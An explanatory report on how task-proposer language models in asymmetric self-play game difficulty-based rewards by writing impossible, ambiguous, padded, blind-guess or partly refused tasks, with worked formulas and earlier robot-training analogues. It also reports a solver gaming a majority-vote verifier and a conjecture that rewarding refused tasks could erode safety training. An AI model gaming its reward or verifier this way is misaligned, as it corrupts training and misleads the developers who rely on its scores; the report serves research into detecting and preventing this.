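# How AI task proposers game the rewards they are trained on

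## What is a task proposer, and what is it rewarded for?

A task proposer is a language model that writes training tasks for another model, the solver. The solver attempts each task, a checking procedure marks the attempts, and a training algorithm adjusts both models according to the marks. Researchers call this asymmetric self-play. It is self-play because the two roles usually start from the same model, and asymmetric because the solver is rewarded for correct answers while the proposer, in most systems, is rewarded for tasks that are hard for the solver. Some papers call the proposer a challenger, conjecturer, setter, questioner or teacher, and the solver a reasoner or student.

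A task proposer is trained with reinforcement learning. A language model picks each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. The training algorithm samples several outputs, gives each a numerical reward, and adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Because the algorithm judges outputs only by their rewards, it reinforces an output that earned a high reward in a way nobody foresaw just as much as one that earned the same reward in the intended way.

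### One round of the loop

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built a version of the loop that many later papers extend or compare themselves with. A single model plays both roles, under different prompts, and the tasks are small Python puzzles. In one of the three puzzle types the solver has to predict what a program will output. The proposer sees a few earlier puzzles, with an instruction to write something different, and produces a program and an input. Suppose it writes the following, with the input `[5, 2, 7]`:

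```python
def f(xs):
    total = 0
    for i, x in enumerate(xs):
        if i % 2 == 0:
            total += x
        else:
            total -= x
    return total * len(xs)
```

Python runs the program before the solver sees anything. The program must finish without an error, return something, avoid certain packages that could damage the system, and give the same output on a second run. Both runs here return 30 (5 − 2 + 7 is 10, times the list's length of 3), so the proposer did not have to work out the answer itself. The task enters the training pool with 30 as its reference answer, which is used to mark the solver's attempts right or wrong.

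The solver now receives the program and the input, but not the output, and makes *k* separate attempts. Let *k* be 8, as in *Explorer-Zero* (2026), a system for long multi-step tasks. Two attempts give 30, four give 42 because they add all three numbers, and two give 10 because they skip the final multiplication. The verifier, which decides whether an answer is correct, accepts the two answers of 30 and rejects the rest. Here the verifier is a Python equality test. Other systems use a test suite, a proof checker, a vote among the solver's own answers or another model's judgement.

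The share of attempts that the verifier accepts is the solve rate, *s*. If *v* is 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 for a rejected one, *CompassPlay* (2026) writes the solve rate of a task *x* with attempts *y*₁ to *y*ₖ as

*s*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σⱼ *v*(*x*, *yⱼ*).

The example gives *s* = 2/8 = 0.25. The proposer's reward for the task is 1 − *s*, or 0.75.

The rewards are then used to update the solver and the proposer. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the attempts at one task with each other. *Spatial-Zero* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives its central formula: the weight of an attempt is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. With two rewards of 1 and six of 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of roughly +1.7 and each wrong one roughly −0.6. The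 update pushes the solver towards the reasoning in the two correct attempts and away from the reasoning in the other six. Zhao and colleagues apply the same principle, but they average over all tasks of one type, separately for the two roles, and also subtract points for wrong or badly formatted answers. The proposer's reward of 0.75 is similarly compared with the rewards for its other proposals. If those averaged 0.3, the proposer becomes more likely to write programs with alternating signs in the next round.

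Implementations differ in how they use the solver's attempts. *Explorer-Zero* uses the eight attempts only to estimate the solve rate. The solver's parameters stay fixed during this step, and it makes fresh attempts when it is its turn to train.

### Why let a model write the tasks?

One reason is that this kind of training needs large numbers of problems with answers a machine can check, and Zhao and colleagues argue that the effort of writing them may soon become unsustainable as models improve. They also worry, more speculatively, that tasks from humans might have little to teach a system that exceeded human ability. The shortage is already a practical problem for models that use tools. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which trains models to answer questions with a search engine, points out that a human demonstration recorded with one set of tools may be useless for a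 model with another set.

The other reason follows from the GRPO formula. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the mean, so every weight is zero and the solver learns nothing from the problem. The same happens when all eight succeed. A fixed collection contains many problems of both kinds, and the set of useful problems in between changes as the solver improves. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) addresses this by taking one target problem and training a proposer to write related problems for the solver to practise on. Its sampling favours tasks with intermediate solve rates, because attempts at near-impossible tasks almost always earn zero.

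Zhao and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4, and that its only human-written training task was a trivial starting program that returns its own input.

### Why the proposer's reward is a stand-in

Developers want tasks with high learning value, which is how much training on a task improves the solver on the problems that matter. Zhao and colleagues describe their proposer's reward as the expected improvement from training on a task, but they calculate it from the solve rate and don't measure improvement.

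The obvious explanation is compute, since measuring learning value directly requires training on the task and seeing what changes. SOAR, a 2026 method by Sundaram and colleagues, trains a copy of the solver on a group of proposed problems, tests the copy on reference problems, and rewards the whole group with the gain in accuracy. When *CompassPlay* reimplemented SOAR for comparison, each step of proposer training needed 16 inner training runs, and 20 steps took 109 GPU-hours. *CompassPlay*'s own method, which estimates learning value with less compute, ran for 200 steps in 95 GPU-hours. A SOAR step therefore took more than ten times as much compute, though this comparison rests on a single run of a reimplementation. SOAR's rewards were also coarse, with only two to four distinct values across 256 candidate tasks.

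Measuring a task's solve rate doesn't require an extra training run. The solver attempts the task a handful of times and the verifier grades each attempt. This takes very little compute compared with an inner training run, and it gives each task its own score. But *CompassPlay* notes that two tasks with the same solve rate can exercise different skills and contribute differently to the target problems. A reward computed from the solve rate alone (a difficulty reward, for short) is the same for both.

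### The main formulas

The simplest reward is 1 − *s*. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses it in experiments on when self-play breaks down, and Lu and colleagues use it for questions that have already passed a check. Zhao and colleagues also use 1 − *s*, but set the reward to zero when all attempts fail or all succeed. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has no outside verifier for its mathematics questions, so it uses the solver's most frequent answer as the reference answer. Its reward peaks when exactly half of the attempts agree with that answer. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) gives a fixed reward of 1 for any question that is neither too easy nor too hard.

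| Rule | Formula | *s* = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut-off (Pu and colleagues) | 1 − *s* | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cut-off at both ends (Zhao and colleagues) | 1 − *s* if 0 < *s* < 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Peak at one half (Huang and colleagues) | 1 − 2\|*s* − ½\| | 0 (cannot occur) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| All or nothing (Chen and colleagues) | 1 if 0 < *s* < 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

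In the last two rows, the solve rate *s* cannot reach zero when a vote supplies the reference answer, because at least one attempt always agrees with it. Huang and colleagues sample ten answers, so the lowest possible value is 0.1. Chen and colleagues therefore treat a question as too hard if all the answers differ. In their programming version, the proposer also writes five unit tests, and *s* is the share of them that the solver's program passes.

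The first two rules differ in one column only, since 1 − *s* is zero at *s* = 1 anyway. That column matters a great deal. The plain rule gives its highest payment to a task that nobody can solve, including a task with no correct answer. And because *s* is an estimate from a few attempts, the cut-off reaches further than the table suggests. Let *q* be the true chance that one attempt succeeds. Under the plain rule the expected reward is 1 − *q*, which is highest at *q* = 0. The cut-off removes a reward of 1 whenever all *k* attempts fail, which happens with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ, so the expected reward becomes

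(1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

With eight attempts, the average reward peaks at about 0.65, when *q* ≈ 0.26. A task that the solver gets right once in a hundred tries earns 0.07 on average, instead of the 0.99 it would earn if the solve rate were measured exactly. Zhao and colleagues say that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most under their rule. This is true on average, but not for a single measurement, where one success in eight earns 0.875 and four earn 0.5. The peak also depends on the number of attempts. With 64, it moves to about *q* = 0.06, so measuring the solve rate more exactly would steer this proposer towards harder tasks.

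When a task's solve rate falls below 0.5, the rules of Zhao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues change the reward in opposite ways. As the solve rate drops from 0.5 to 0.25, the reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75 under Zhao and colleagues' rule and falls from 1 to 0.5 under Huang and colleagues' rule. This literature therefore has no agreed best difficulty, though its rules agree in giving no reward for tasks the solver always gets right.

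Most systems combine the formula with other terms. Huang and colleagues subtract a repetition penalty equal to the share of the batch made up of similarly worded questions, so a question whose near-copies fill half the batch loses 0.5. They do not let the result fall below zero. Systems also differ in how they treat invalid tasks. *Explorer-Zero* gives them a reward of zero, Li and colleagues give them −1, and Lu and colleagues discard them before computing any reward.

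Difficulty rewards are still in use in late 2026. *MORE* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a method that also teaches a model how long to reason about each task, gives the proposer 1 − *s* for a valid task that at least one of eight attempts solves, and adds terms for the length and form of the proposer's output. The 1 − *s* formula is the same as Zhao and colleagues', in different notation. Li and colleagues train a proposer to design three-dimensional scenes and questions about them. One third of its reward is for difficulty, measured by a frozen solver's accuracy against answers computed from the scene's geometry. The rest is for variety and for whether a program can build the scene.

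They also tested how much the difficulty term helps. With their smallest model, the full method raised the average score over six spatial-reasoning benchmarks from 47.78 to 50.53. The average reached 49.61 without the difficulty term, and 49.37 without training the proposer at all. The reward helps, but more than half of the gain came without a trained proposer.

### Three ways the loop can fail

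Self-play training often stalls or collapses, and quite different faults can lie behind it.

The solver can game its verifier. Pu and colleagues trained a solver that made 16 attempts at each task, and rewarded each attempt with the share of attempts that gave the same answer. When every readable proposal could enter the training pool, the solver settled within roughly 200 steps on answers that matched each other almost perfectly and were almost always wrong. This agreement inflated the solver's own reward, while its accuracy on held-out output-prediction tasks fell from about 14 per cent before training to below 1 per cent.

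A loop can also run out of useful tasks without anyone's reward being inflated. Pu and colleagues find that even their stable runs reach a ceiling, which they attribute to the proposer's limited ability to invent new problems. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes a related decline in subjects without a mechanical verifier, where the proposer drifts towards clean, familiar tasks like those in its original training text and leaves out rare but demanding ones. The paper also predicts that difficulty in these subjects will swing between trivial and hopeless, because there is no success rate to guide it. A proposer in this state may still meet every criterion it is rewarded for.

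The rest of this report covers a separate fault, in which the proposer games its own reward. This happens when the proposer's measured reward rises but its tasks don't become more useful to learn from, for instance because the questions are wrong or needlessly complicated. Lu and colleagues saw this risk in their own design, where the proposer receives an answer and must write a search question that leads to it, for a reward of 1 − *s*. They write that without a further check the game is "easily hacked", because a proposer that keeps writing incorrect questions will always defeat the solver. They therefore accept a question only if the solver can answer it when given the documents that the proposer found.

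The three faults can look alike on a benchmark curve. Huang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model rose to an average of 49.07 in mathematics over three rounds of self-play, then fell to 46.52 in the fourth. Any of the three faults could produce that curve, and telling them apart requires examining the tasks and checking the reference answers independently.

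## Which tasks earn the reward without teaching anything?

A difficulty reward depends only on how many of the solver's attempts the verifier accepts. A low count can mean that the task is hard or that the task is flawed. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (Lai, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls the second case "spurious difficulty". *SPICE* (2025), a self-play system that draws on a collection of documents, criticizes the reward 1 − *s* more broadly, saying that it "conflates difficulty with learning value". This criticism also covers tasks that are valid but useless as practice.

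### Six substitutes for difficulty

Suppose the verifier accepts two of the solver's eight attempts. The task might be a counting problem that requires an idea the solver finds a quarter of the time. Developers want such tasks because training can make the solver find the idea more often. But at least six other kinds of task can also have a low solve rate. The examples in the table are invented.

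| Kind | Example | Why attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | Find two even whole numbers that add up to 17. | No answer exists. |
| Wrong reference answer | A price rises by 20 per cent, then falls by 20 per cent. What is the overall change? (Reference answer: none.) | The verifier rejects the correct answer, a fall of 4 per cent. |
| Ambiguous question | How many whole numbers are there between 3 and 10? | The answer is six without the end points and eight with them, but the verifier accepts only one. |
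| Unpredictable output | Predict what a program prints when it picks one of four colours at random. | No reasoning can reveal the pick. |
| Padding | Start with 48 and carry out thirteen simple sums, each on the result of the last. | One slip anywhere spoils the final answer. |
| Declined task | What is a kidnapper's 15 per cent share of a ransom of 2,400? | The solver refuses some or all of the time. |

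Several of these kinds of task appear in real training runs. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found ambiguous definitions, missing conditions and contradictory assumptions in the questions that the *R-Zero* proposer wrote. Output can also be unpredictable without a deliberate random choice. Pu and colleagues name decimal numbers, the order in which a set prints, side effects and noise in the program that runs the code as possible sources.

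The six kinds affect the solver differently. If every attempt at an impossible task fails, the solver's parameters don't change and the only loss is computing time. With the random colours, some attempts are correct by chance, and training reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess. A wrong reference answer can do more damage. Many people mistakenly think that the two price changes cancel out, and weak solvers make the same mistake. If two attempts in eight make it, the verifier accepts them and the update makes the mistake more likely.

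Padding is harder to judge, because long calculations can be useful practice. Lai and colleagues trained a proposer to write integration problems and measured the size of each valid problem by counting its operations, variables and constants. The average size rose from 24 to 31 to 44 over three rounds. The solver's accuracy on a held-out set of human-written integrals rose from 43.3 per cent before training to 64.7, 67.1 and 67.8 per cent after the three rounds, so the last increase in size came with a gain of only 0.7 percentage points. Padding could explain the small gain, but gains usually shrink as training goes on, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

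Some bad tasks lower the proposer's reward, so they are not exploits. *Tempo-Zero* (2026), in which a proposer writes multiple-choice questions about videos, warns that the wording and the options can be ambiguous or invalid, or can leak the answer. A leaked answer makes a question useless, but it also makes the question easier to solve, which lowers a reward for difficulty. Training will therefore tend to remove leaks and keep ambiguity.

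A good task can also lose its value through repetition. *J-Zero* (2026), which adds a trained judge to the proposer and solver, warns that rewarding difficulty alone may lead to near-duplicate tasks. *R-Zero* penalises similar tasks, but it judges similarity by wording. Li, Huang and colleagues had a stronger model sort 200 questions from the fifth round by their underlying mathematics, and the three most common types made up 59.5 per cent. *R-Zero*'s wording test had split the largest type into 22 groups. If a type fills half a batch and the test splits it into 22 equal groups, the penalty for each of its questions is only about 0.02 instead of 0.5.

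*X-Coder* (2026), a project that generates programming-contest problems, gives a rough idea of how often low solve rates come from faulty tasks. DeepSeek's R1-0528 passed fewer than a fifth of the tests on 13.12 per cent of the problems, and the stronger GPT-5-High did equally badly on 3.07 per cent. The paper suggests that the problems GPT-5-High fails are ambiguous, underspecified, unsolvable or wrongly labelled. If R1-0528 also fails all of them, they make up nearly a quarter of the problems it fails, compared with 3 per cent of the whole collection. The true share of faulty problems may be lower, since some of these may be very hard instead. Still, choosing tasks for their low solve rates raises the proportion of faulty ones, even before a proposer has learned anything from its reward.

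### A blind guess earns almost the maximum

Under the rule of Zhao and colleagues, 1 − *s* with a cut-off at both ends, a task with a true success chance of *q* earns on average

(1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)⁸

when the solver makes eight attempts. Now take a four-option question that the solver has no way of answering, so that it picks an option at random. Its success chance is 0.25, and the average reward is

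0.75 − 0.75⁸ = 0.750 − 0.100 = 0.650.

The highest average any task can reach under this rule is 0.6501, and the blind guess gets 0.6499. A genuine problem that the solver gets right half the time earns 0.500 − 0.004 = 0.496.

The random colours also earn 0.650, as does a task that the solver refuses three times out of four and solves the rest of the time. An ambiguous question with three equally likely readings, one of which matches the reference answer, earns 0.628.

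A proposer can earn the same reward by padding a task with sums the solver already knows how to do. If the solver gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, and its slips are independent, it completes a thirteen-step task with probability 0.9¹³, or about 0.254, and the average reward is again 0.650. If training then raises the accuracy per step to 95 per cent, the solver completes the thirteen-step task about half of the time and the reward falls to 0.48, but lengthening the task to 26 steps brings it back to 0.65. The proposer can therefore keep its reward up by making tasks longer, without requiring any new skill.

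An honest problem with a success chance of 0.25 also earns 0.650, so it starts with the same reward as the blind guess. Once practice has raised the solver's success chance on the honest problem to 0.8, the reward for that problem has dropped to 0.2. Practice can't improve a truly blind guess, so its reward stays at 0.650. To keep earning high rewards from honest tasks, a proposer has to find new ones, but it can keep reusing the same kind of guessing question.

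### Ambiguity pays under a majority vote

The reward that Huang and colleagues use in *R-Zero*, 1 − 2|*s* − ½|, is highest when half of the ten sampled answers match the most common one.

Consider the question about whole numbers between 3 and 10, and suppose the solver answers six or eight with equal probability. An exact five-five split happens only about a quarter of the time. On average, the larger group contains 6.23 of the ten answers, so the expected majority share is 0.623. The average reward is

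1 − 2 × (0.623 − 0.5) ≈ 0.75.

A clear question on which 80 per cent of the answers agree earns 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. A question with three equally defensible answers earns about 0.87 on average, even more than a question with two, because the most common of the three is usually given close to half the time.

A clear question also earns about 0.75 if the solver gets it right half of the time and its wrong answers are all different, so the rule rewards ambiguity as much as the difficulty that Huang and colleagues were aiming for. But the ambiguous question has a worse label, because its reference answer comes from whichever reading won the vote. The advantage of ambiguity may also fade, since training on that label could push the solver towards one reading.

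The same agreement count determines which questions the solver trains on. Huang and colleagues keep a question if between three and seven of the ten answers match the majority. They say this filter controls quality as well as difficulty, because very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or ill-posed. The lower limit removes ambiguous questions when their answers scatter widely. But at least five answers always agree on the question with two possible readings, so the lower limit never removes it, and it passes the filter 89 per cent of the time. The clear question with 80 per cent agreement passes only about 32 per cent of the time, because its agreement is usually above the upper limit, which is meant to exclude questions that are too easy.

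Li, Huang and colleagues sampled 200 of *R-Zero*'s questions from each of five rounds and had GPT-5.6-Sol judge whether they were valid. The valid share fell from 76.5 per cent in the first round to 39.5 per cent in the fifth. Among the fifth-round questions that passed the agreement filter, only 27.64 per cent were valid, so the filter lowered the share of valid questions in the training data. These figures don't prove that the reward caused the decline, because a proposer that attempts harder questions may make more mistakes in writing them. The study also relies on one model's judgement of validity.

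### What zero reward for unsolved tasks achieves

Zhao and colleagues give no reward when all attempts fail, which blocks the simplest exploit. Under plain 1 − *s*, a proposer could earn the full reward every time by asking for two even numbers that add up to 17. With the cut-off, that task earns nothing as long as no attempt matches the reference answer the proposer supplied. A task with a wrong reference answer also earns nothing if the solver never produces that answer.

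The cut-off keeps every task that the solver occasionally gets right, whether through skill or luck. That includes the blind guess, the partly refused task, the padded calculation and the ambiguous question. It also includes tasks whose wrong reference answer matches a common mistake, such as "no change" in the price example.

A penalty for unsolved tasks looks stricter, but for valid tasks it changes less than one might expect. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, train a model to plant bugs in real software and then repair them. A bug that fails their consistency checks earns −1. A valid bug earns −0.8 if all repair attempts fail or all succeed, and 1 − 1.8*s* otherwise. Some algebra shows that for valid bugs this equals

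1.8 × (Zhao and colleagues' reward) − 0.8.

The best success chance therefore stays the same. Because GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, the change cancels out within a group of valid bugs. It does let Wei and colleagues distinguish a bug that fails the checks from a valid bug that nobody repaired.

A task that earns zero reward can also be used in training. Shi and colleagues use the same cut-off, but they add every task that runs properly to the pool the solver later draws on for practice, even if all eight attempts at it failed.

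Some of the unsolved tasks that the cut-off leaves unrewarded are sound. Lai and colleagues check their integration problems by differentiating the proposed answer, which does not depend on whether the solver succeeds. Valid problems that the solver never got right in ten attempts made up 4.6, 7.0 and 8.7 per cent of all candidates in the three rounds. A rule based only on the solve rate has to give these problems the same reward as impossible ones. The immediate loss for the solver is small, because it learns nothing from a problem while all its attempts fail, but the proposer gets no reward for writing valid problems of this kind.

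### Why no intent is needed

If a proposer produces some faulty tasks by accident and those tasks score above average, the training update makes similar tasks more likely. The proposer can therefore come to exploit its reward without a plan, and without any information about the reward formula or the faults in its tasks.

Proposers often produce faulty tasks by accident. When Lai and colleagues began reinforcement learning, only 30.6 per cent of the integration problems their proposer wrote had a correct reference answer. The proposer had not yet received any reward for difficulty, so those errors came from its limited ability. A reward that favoured errors would have had many to reinforce from the first step.

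An advantage in reward can add up quickly. Suppose 5 per cent of a proposer's tasks are blind four-option guesses, with an average reward of 0.650, and the rest are honest problems that the solver gets right half of the time, with an average reward of 0.496. Suppose also that each update multiplies the probability of each kind by *e* raised to its average reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The odds of a guess then grow by a factor of *e*^0.154, or about 1.17, with each update. After 20 updates, about half of the tasks are guesses, even though the calculation doesn't assume that the proposer represents a goal. Real updates are noisier and may be much smaller. Honest problems with a success rate closer to the one that earns the most reward would also remove the advantage until the solver learned them.

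The process also works in reverse, with errors becoming rarer once they stop earning a reward. Lai and colleagues reward only problems whose reference answer passes the check. Over the first 50 training steps, the share of problems with a correct reference answer rose from 30.6 to 65.2 per cent.

### A conjecture about distasteful tasks

The declined task is the most speculative of the six in the table. It comes from *Absolute Zero: Alpha Zero for LLM*, a LessWrong discussion of Zhao and colleagues' work. One commenter suggested that a proposer might discover problems that are hard because the solver finds them ethically distasteful, for instance because they involve hacking or their wording implies harm to someone. The solver would then learn to overcome its reluctance to earn its own reward, which could make it behave badly in general. The commenter offered no experiment to support this.

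The last step relies on a finding by Betley, Tan and colleagues, whose abstract Willison (2025) quotes on his weblog. They report that models trained to write insecure code without telling the user then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in response to prompts unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. The finding may not carry over to self-play, because predicting the output of a program with unpleasant variable names is different from secretly writing insecure code.

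The reward does allow the earlier steps. A task that the solver always refuses has a solve rate of zero, so it earns nothing under the cut-off. A task that the solver refuses in six of eight attempts and solves in the other two earns 0.75, and the solver's update then reinforces the two attempts in which it complied. But this requires a solver that already refuses some tasks, and Huang and colleagues, for example, start from base models, which have had little or no training to refuse.

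Zhao and colleagues report that a version of their system built on Llama-3.1-8B occasionally produced worrying reasoning, which they call an "uh-oh moment". *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* adds that models with safety training may keep unsafe tendencies that self-play could strengthen. Neither paper's point shows that a proposer earns reward from refusals. A direct test would be to record how often the solver refuses each proposed task and check whether frequently refused tasks become more common as the proposer trains.

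## How did goal-setting agents game their rewards before language models?

Between 2017 and 2021, researchers who trained simulated robots and game characters encountered several of the exploits described above. Their proposers moved objects, picked places to reach or built mazes instead of writing questions, and the solver had to act in the same simulated world. The reward rules in this work are simple enough to follow step by step, and most of the fixes have a counterpart in language-model training.

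### Charging the proposer for its own time

*Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) describes a game between a proposer, Alice, and a solver, Bob. Alice takes some actions and then stops. In one version, Bob has to return the environment to its starting state. In the other, the environment resets and Bob has to reach the state in which Alice stopped.

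Bob loses a little reward for every step. Alice's reward, up to a scaling constant, is

max(0, *t*_B − *t*_A),

where *t*_A is the number of steps Alice took and *t*_B the number Bob took. If Bob fails, *t*_B counts as all the time that Alice left in the episode.

The simplest test used a hallway of 25 states in a row. Each agent could step left, step right or stop, and Bob had to return to Alice's starting point. The walks in the table are invented and assume that episodes last at most 30 steps.

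| What happens | *t*_A | *t*_B | Reward if Alice earned *t*_B alone | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice walks 5 steps and Bob walks straight back | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Alice walks 10 steps and Bob walks straight back | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Alice walks 3 steps and Bob never gets back | 3 | 27 | 27 | 24 |
| Alice walks 12 steps and Bob never gets back | 12 | 18 | 18 | 6 |

If Alice's reward were *t*_B alone, it could double that reward by walking twice as far along a route Bob already knew. This is the same exploit as padding a calculation with easy sums, and subtracting Alice's own time, *t*_A, removes the incentive for it. Alice also gets less when Bob fails on a long walk than on a short one, since the reward for a failure here is 30 − 2*t*_A. Alice does best with the quickest task that Bob can't do, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues expected to lie just beyond Bob's current ability.

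Bob's test was to travel between randomly chosen states of the hallway. An agent that practised only on such trips had few early successes and learned slowly. An Alice that stepped left or right at random gave Bob an easier start but later held it back, because thirty random steps typically end only five or six states away, so Bob never saw a long trip. With a trained Alice, Bob did about as well as an agent that received an explicit bonus for visiting rarely seen states. Training Alice therefore helped, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of the penalty in her reward, because it did not include a trained Alice without one.

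Sukhbaatar and colleagues also argue that, in a small, fully reversible world, the game should end with Bob knowing the shortest route for every task. Suppose that neither agent can improve while the other stays the same. Alice must then be earning nothing, because a positive reward would mean that Bob was slower than her at some task and could improve by taking the shortest route. There also can't be a task whose shortest route Bob doesn't know, because Alice could earn a reward by proposing it.

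This argument assumes that each agent can switch to any better strategy, however different from its current one. But training changes strategies in small steps, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues concede that the agents can get stuck. In a task with a simulated swimming worm, Alice settled on one direction and mostly taught Bob to swim that way.

They also describe an exploit that works even though Alice's own steps are subtracted from her reward. In the undo version, some changes take longer to reverse than to make. If Alice can slide down a slope in 3 steps and the quickest way back takes 10, she gets a reward of 7 every time, even after Bob has learned the quickest route. Practice can't reduce that gap, just as it can't improve a blind guess between four options.

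Even without an exploit, Alice's reward formula does not account for what Bob needs to learn. In one maze, the target task required Bob to switch on a light, open a door and reach a flag. When most practice episodes began with the light already on, the undo version helped Bob and the repeat version did poorly, although Alice's reward formula was the same in both. Sukhbaatar and colleagues explain that undoing Alice's actions usually meant switching the light back on, the first step of the target task.

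In language-model systems, the closest counterpart to the penalty on Alice's steps is a reward term for the length of the proposer's output, such as the one Shi and colleagues use. Output length is a much weaker measure of effort. Someone can reach Alice's final state in the number of steps she took, but a two-line program can take a million steps to run.

### When the reward drops to zero

A rule that removes an exploit can also leave the proposer with nothing to learn from. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested Alice and Bob in a maze with a fixed goal. Alice started at the goal, moved away and stopped, and Bob had to return from there. Bob learned faster than an agent that practised from random starting points, but then got stuck and failed to learn to reach the goal from more than 40 per cent of starting points.

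Florensa and colleagues trace the problem to Alice. Its best stopping place is the nearest state from which Bob can't get back, because this keeps *t*_A small and makes *t*_B as large as possible. To show this, they built an artificial Bob that could return from anywhere within a certain radius of the goal but from nowhere outside it. After ten rounds of training, Alice always stopped in the same small area just outside this circle, although other points around the edge would have earned as much.

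They then enlarged the circle, as if Bob had improved. Bob could now return from Alice's usual stopping place faster than Alice could get there, so her reward was zero. Small changes to her route also earned zero, so the training algorithm had nothing to reinforce and Alice kept proposing tasks that Bob had mastered. A solver gets stuck in much the same way when all its attempts at a problem fail. Alice's behavior here isn't reward gaming, since it earned her no reward.

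Some of the same researchers had criticised the method before, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied that the earlier analysis relied on a sudden jump in Bob's ability, which was unlikely in practice. That reply would also apply to the enlarged circle, but not to the maze, where Bob improved through ordinary training. The maze result may also have been caused by how Alice chose its movements. Alice drew them from a single bell curve, which favours one direction at a time, whereas the agents in the original experiments chose from a list of separate actions. Florensa and colleagues think both causes contributed.

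Their own method does not use Alice. It takes random steps outwards from the goal and trains the solver on starting points from which it succeeds between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues' agreement filter uses a similar band. Random steps through a maze can only lead to places that exist, and the method assumes that there is a way back to the goal, whereas a mathematics question can fall within the band and have no correct answer.

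### Goals that the proposer has already reached

*Asymmetric Self-Play for Automatic Goal Discovery in Robotic Manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) used the repeat version to train a simulated robot arm. Alice moves objects around on a table for a fixed number of steps, and their final positions become the goal. Bob, with an identical arm, then starts from the original arrangement and has to reproduce the final one. Alice can't earn a reward by setting an impossible goal, because it has just reached the goal itself. The goal can't have a wrong reference answer either, because the simulator records where the objects ended up.

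Plappert and colleagues add checks for goals that are attainable but unwanted. If Alice moves nothing, Bob could succeed without acting, and if an object falls off the table, the goal may be awkward to reach. Both kinds of goal are invalid and end the episode. If a goal places an object outside the area that the arm can reach and the camera can see, Alice loses 3 points, but the game continues.

| Alice's goal | Alice's reward if Bob fails | Alice's reward if Bob succeeds |
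|---|---|---|
| Valid, inside the area | 6 | 1 |
| Valid, outside the area | 3 | −2 |
| Invalid | 0 (Bob never tries) | 0 (Bob never tries) |

Alice can still game these rewards once Bob has become good at ordinary goals, because the penalty is then too small to deter her. If Bob fails at a share *p* of the goals inside the area, each one earns Alice 1 + 5*p* on average. An outside goal at which Bob always fails earns her 3, which is more whenever *p* is below 0.4.

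Alice could also exploit how whole episodes are scored. An episode has up to five goals, and once Bob fails at one, the rest count as failures without Bob attempting them. If Bob fails at the first goal, Alice can follow it with four trivial ones and still earn 5 × 6 = 30 points, the same as for five hard goals. If Bob fails only at the last goal, Alice earns 10. The scoring rules allow these exploits, but the experiments do not show that Alice used them.

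An attainable goal can also be too hard to learn from, especially if Alice reached it by accident. When Bob fails, Plappert and colleagues therefore also train it to imitate Alice's actions. They leave out goals Bob has already solved, because Alice's route may be worse than Bob's.

They then removed parts of the method one at a time and tested Bob on four skills with one or two blocks: pushing, flipping, picking up and stacking. Bob never trained on these tasks directly. Without imitating Alice, Bob failed at all four, so attainable goals were not enough on their own. When Bob also imitated Alice on goals it had already solved, learning became unstable on the flipping task. With one goal per episode instead of five, Bob learned more slowly and less steadily. These tests measure Bob's skill, so they can't show how often Alice earned its reward with useless goals.

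Plappert and colleagues had also dropped the penalty for the time Alice took. When they added a time-based reward back to their best configuration, the results were very similar. The fixed length of Alice's turn may explain this, because it already limits how much Alice can lengthen a task.

Developers continued to write penalties by hand. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (Jansonnie, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reused the method to teach a robot arm basic movements that it could combine later. The researchers penalised Alice for placing a cube outside a workspace 35 centimetres across, and describe such penalties as a way to stop Alice from setting goals too complex for Bob.

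Zhao and colleagues get a similar guarantee by running the proposer's program, and other language-model systems build tasks from known solutions. But running a program gives only the answer, not the reasoning behind it, so a solver that fails has nothing like Alice's path to imitate.

### Impossible mazes and the regret reward

Alice's guarantee doesn't hold when the proposer builds the environment instead of acting in it. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained an adversary to lay out mazes by choosing the solver's starting point, the goal and the position of each block. An adversary rewarded for the solver's failure can earn the maximum reward by walling in the goal. The plain 1 − *s* rule has the same weakness.

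A separate experiment shows how this affects training. Dennis and colleagues had an adversary push on the joints of a simulated hopping robot, and they raised the limit on the adversary's strength over the first 300 rounds. Once the adversary reached full strength, it drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there for the rest of training.

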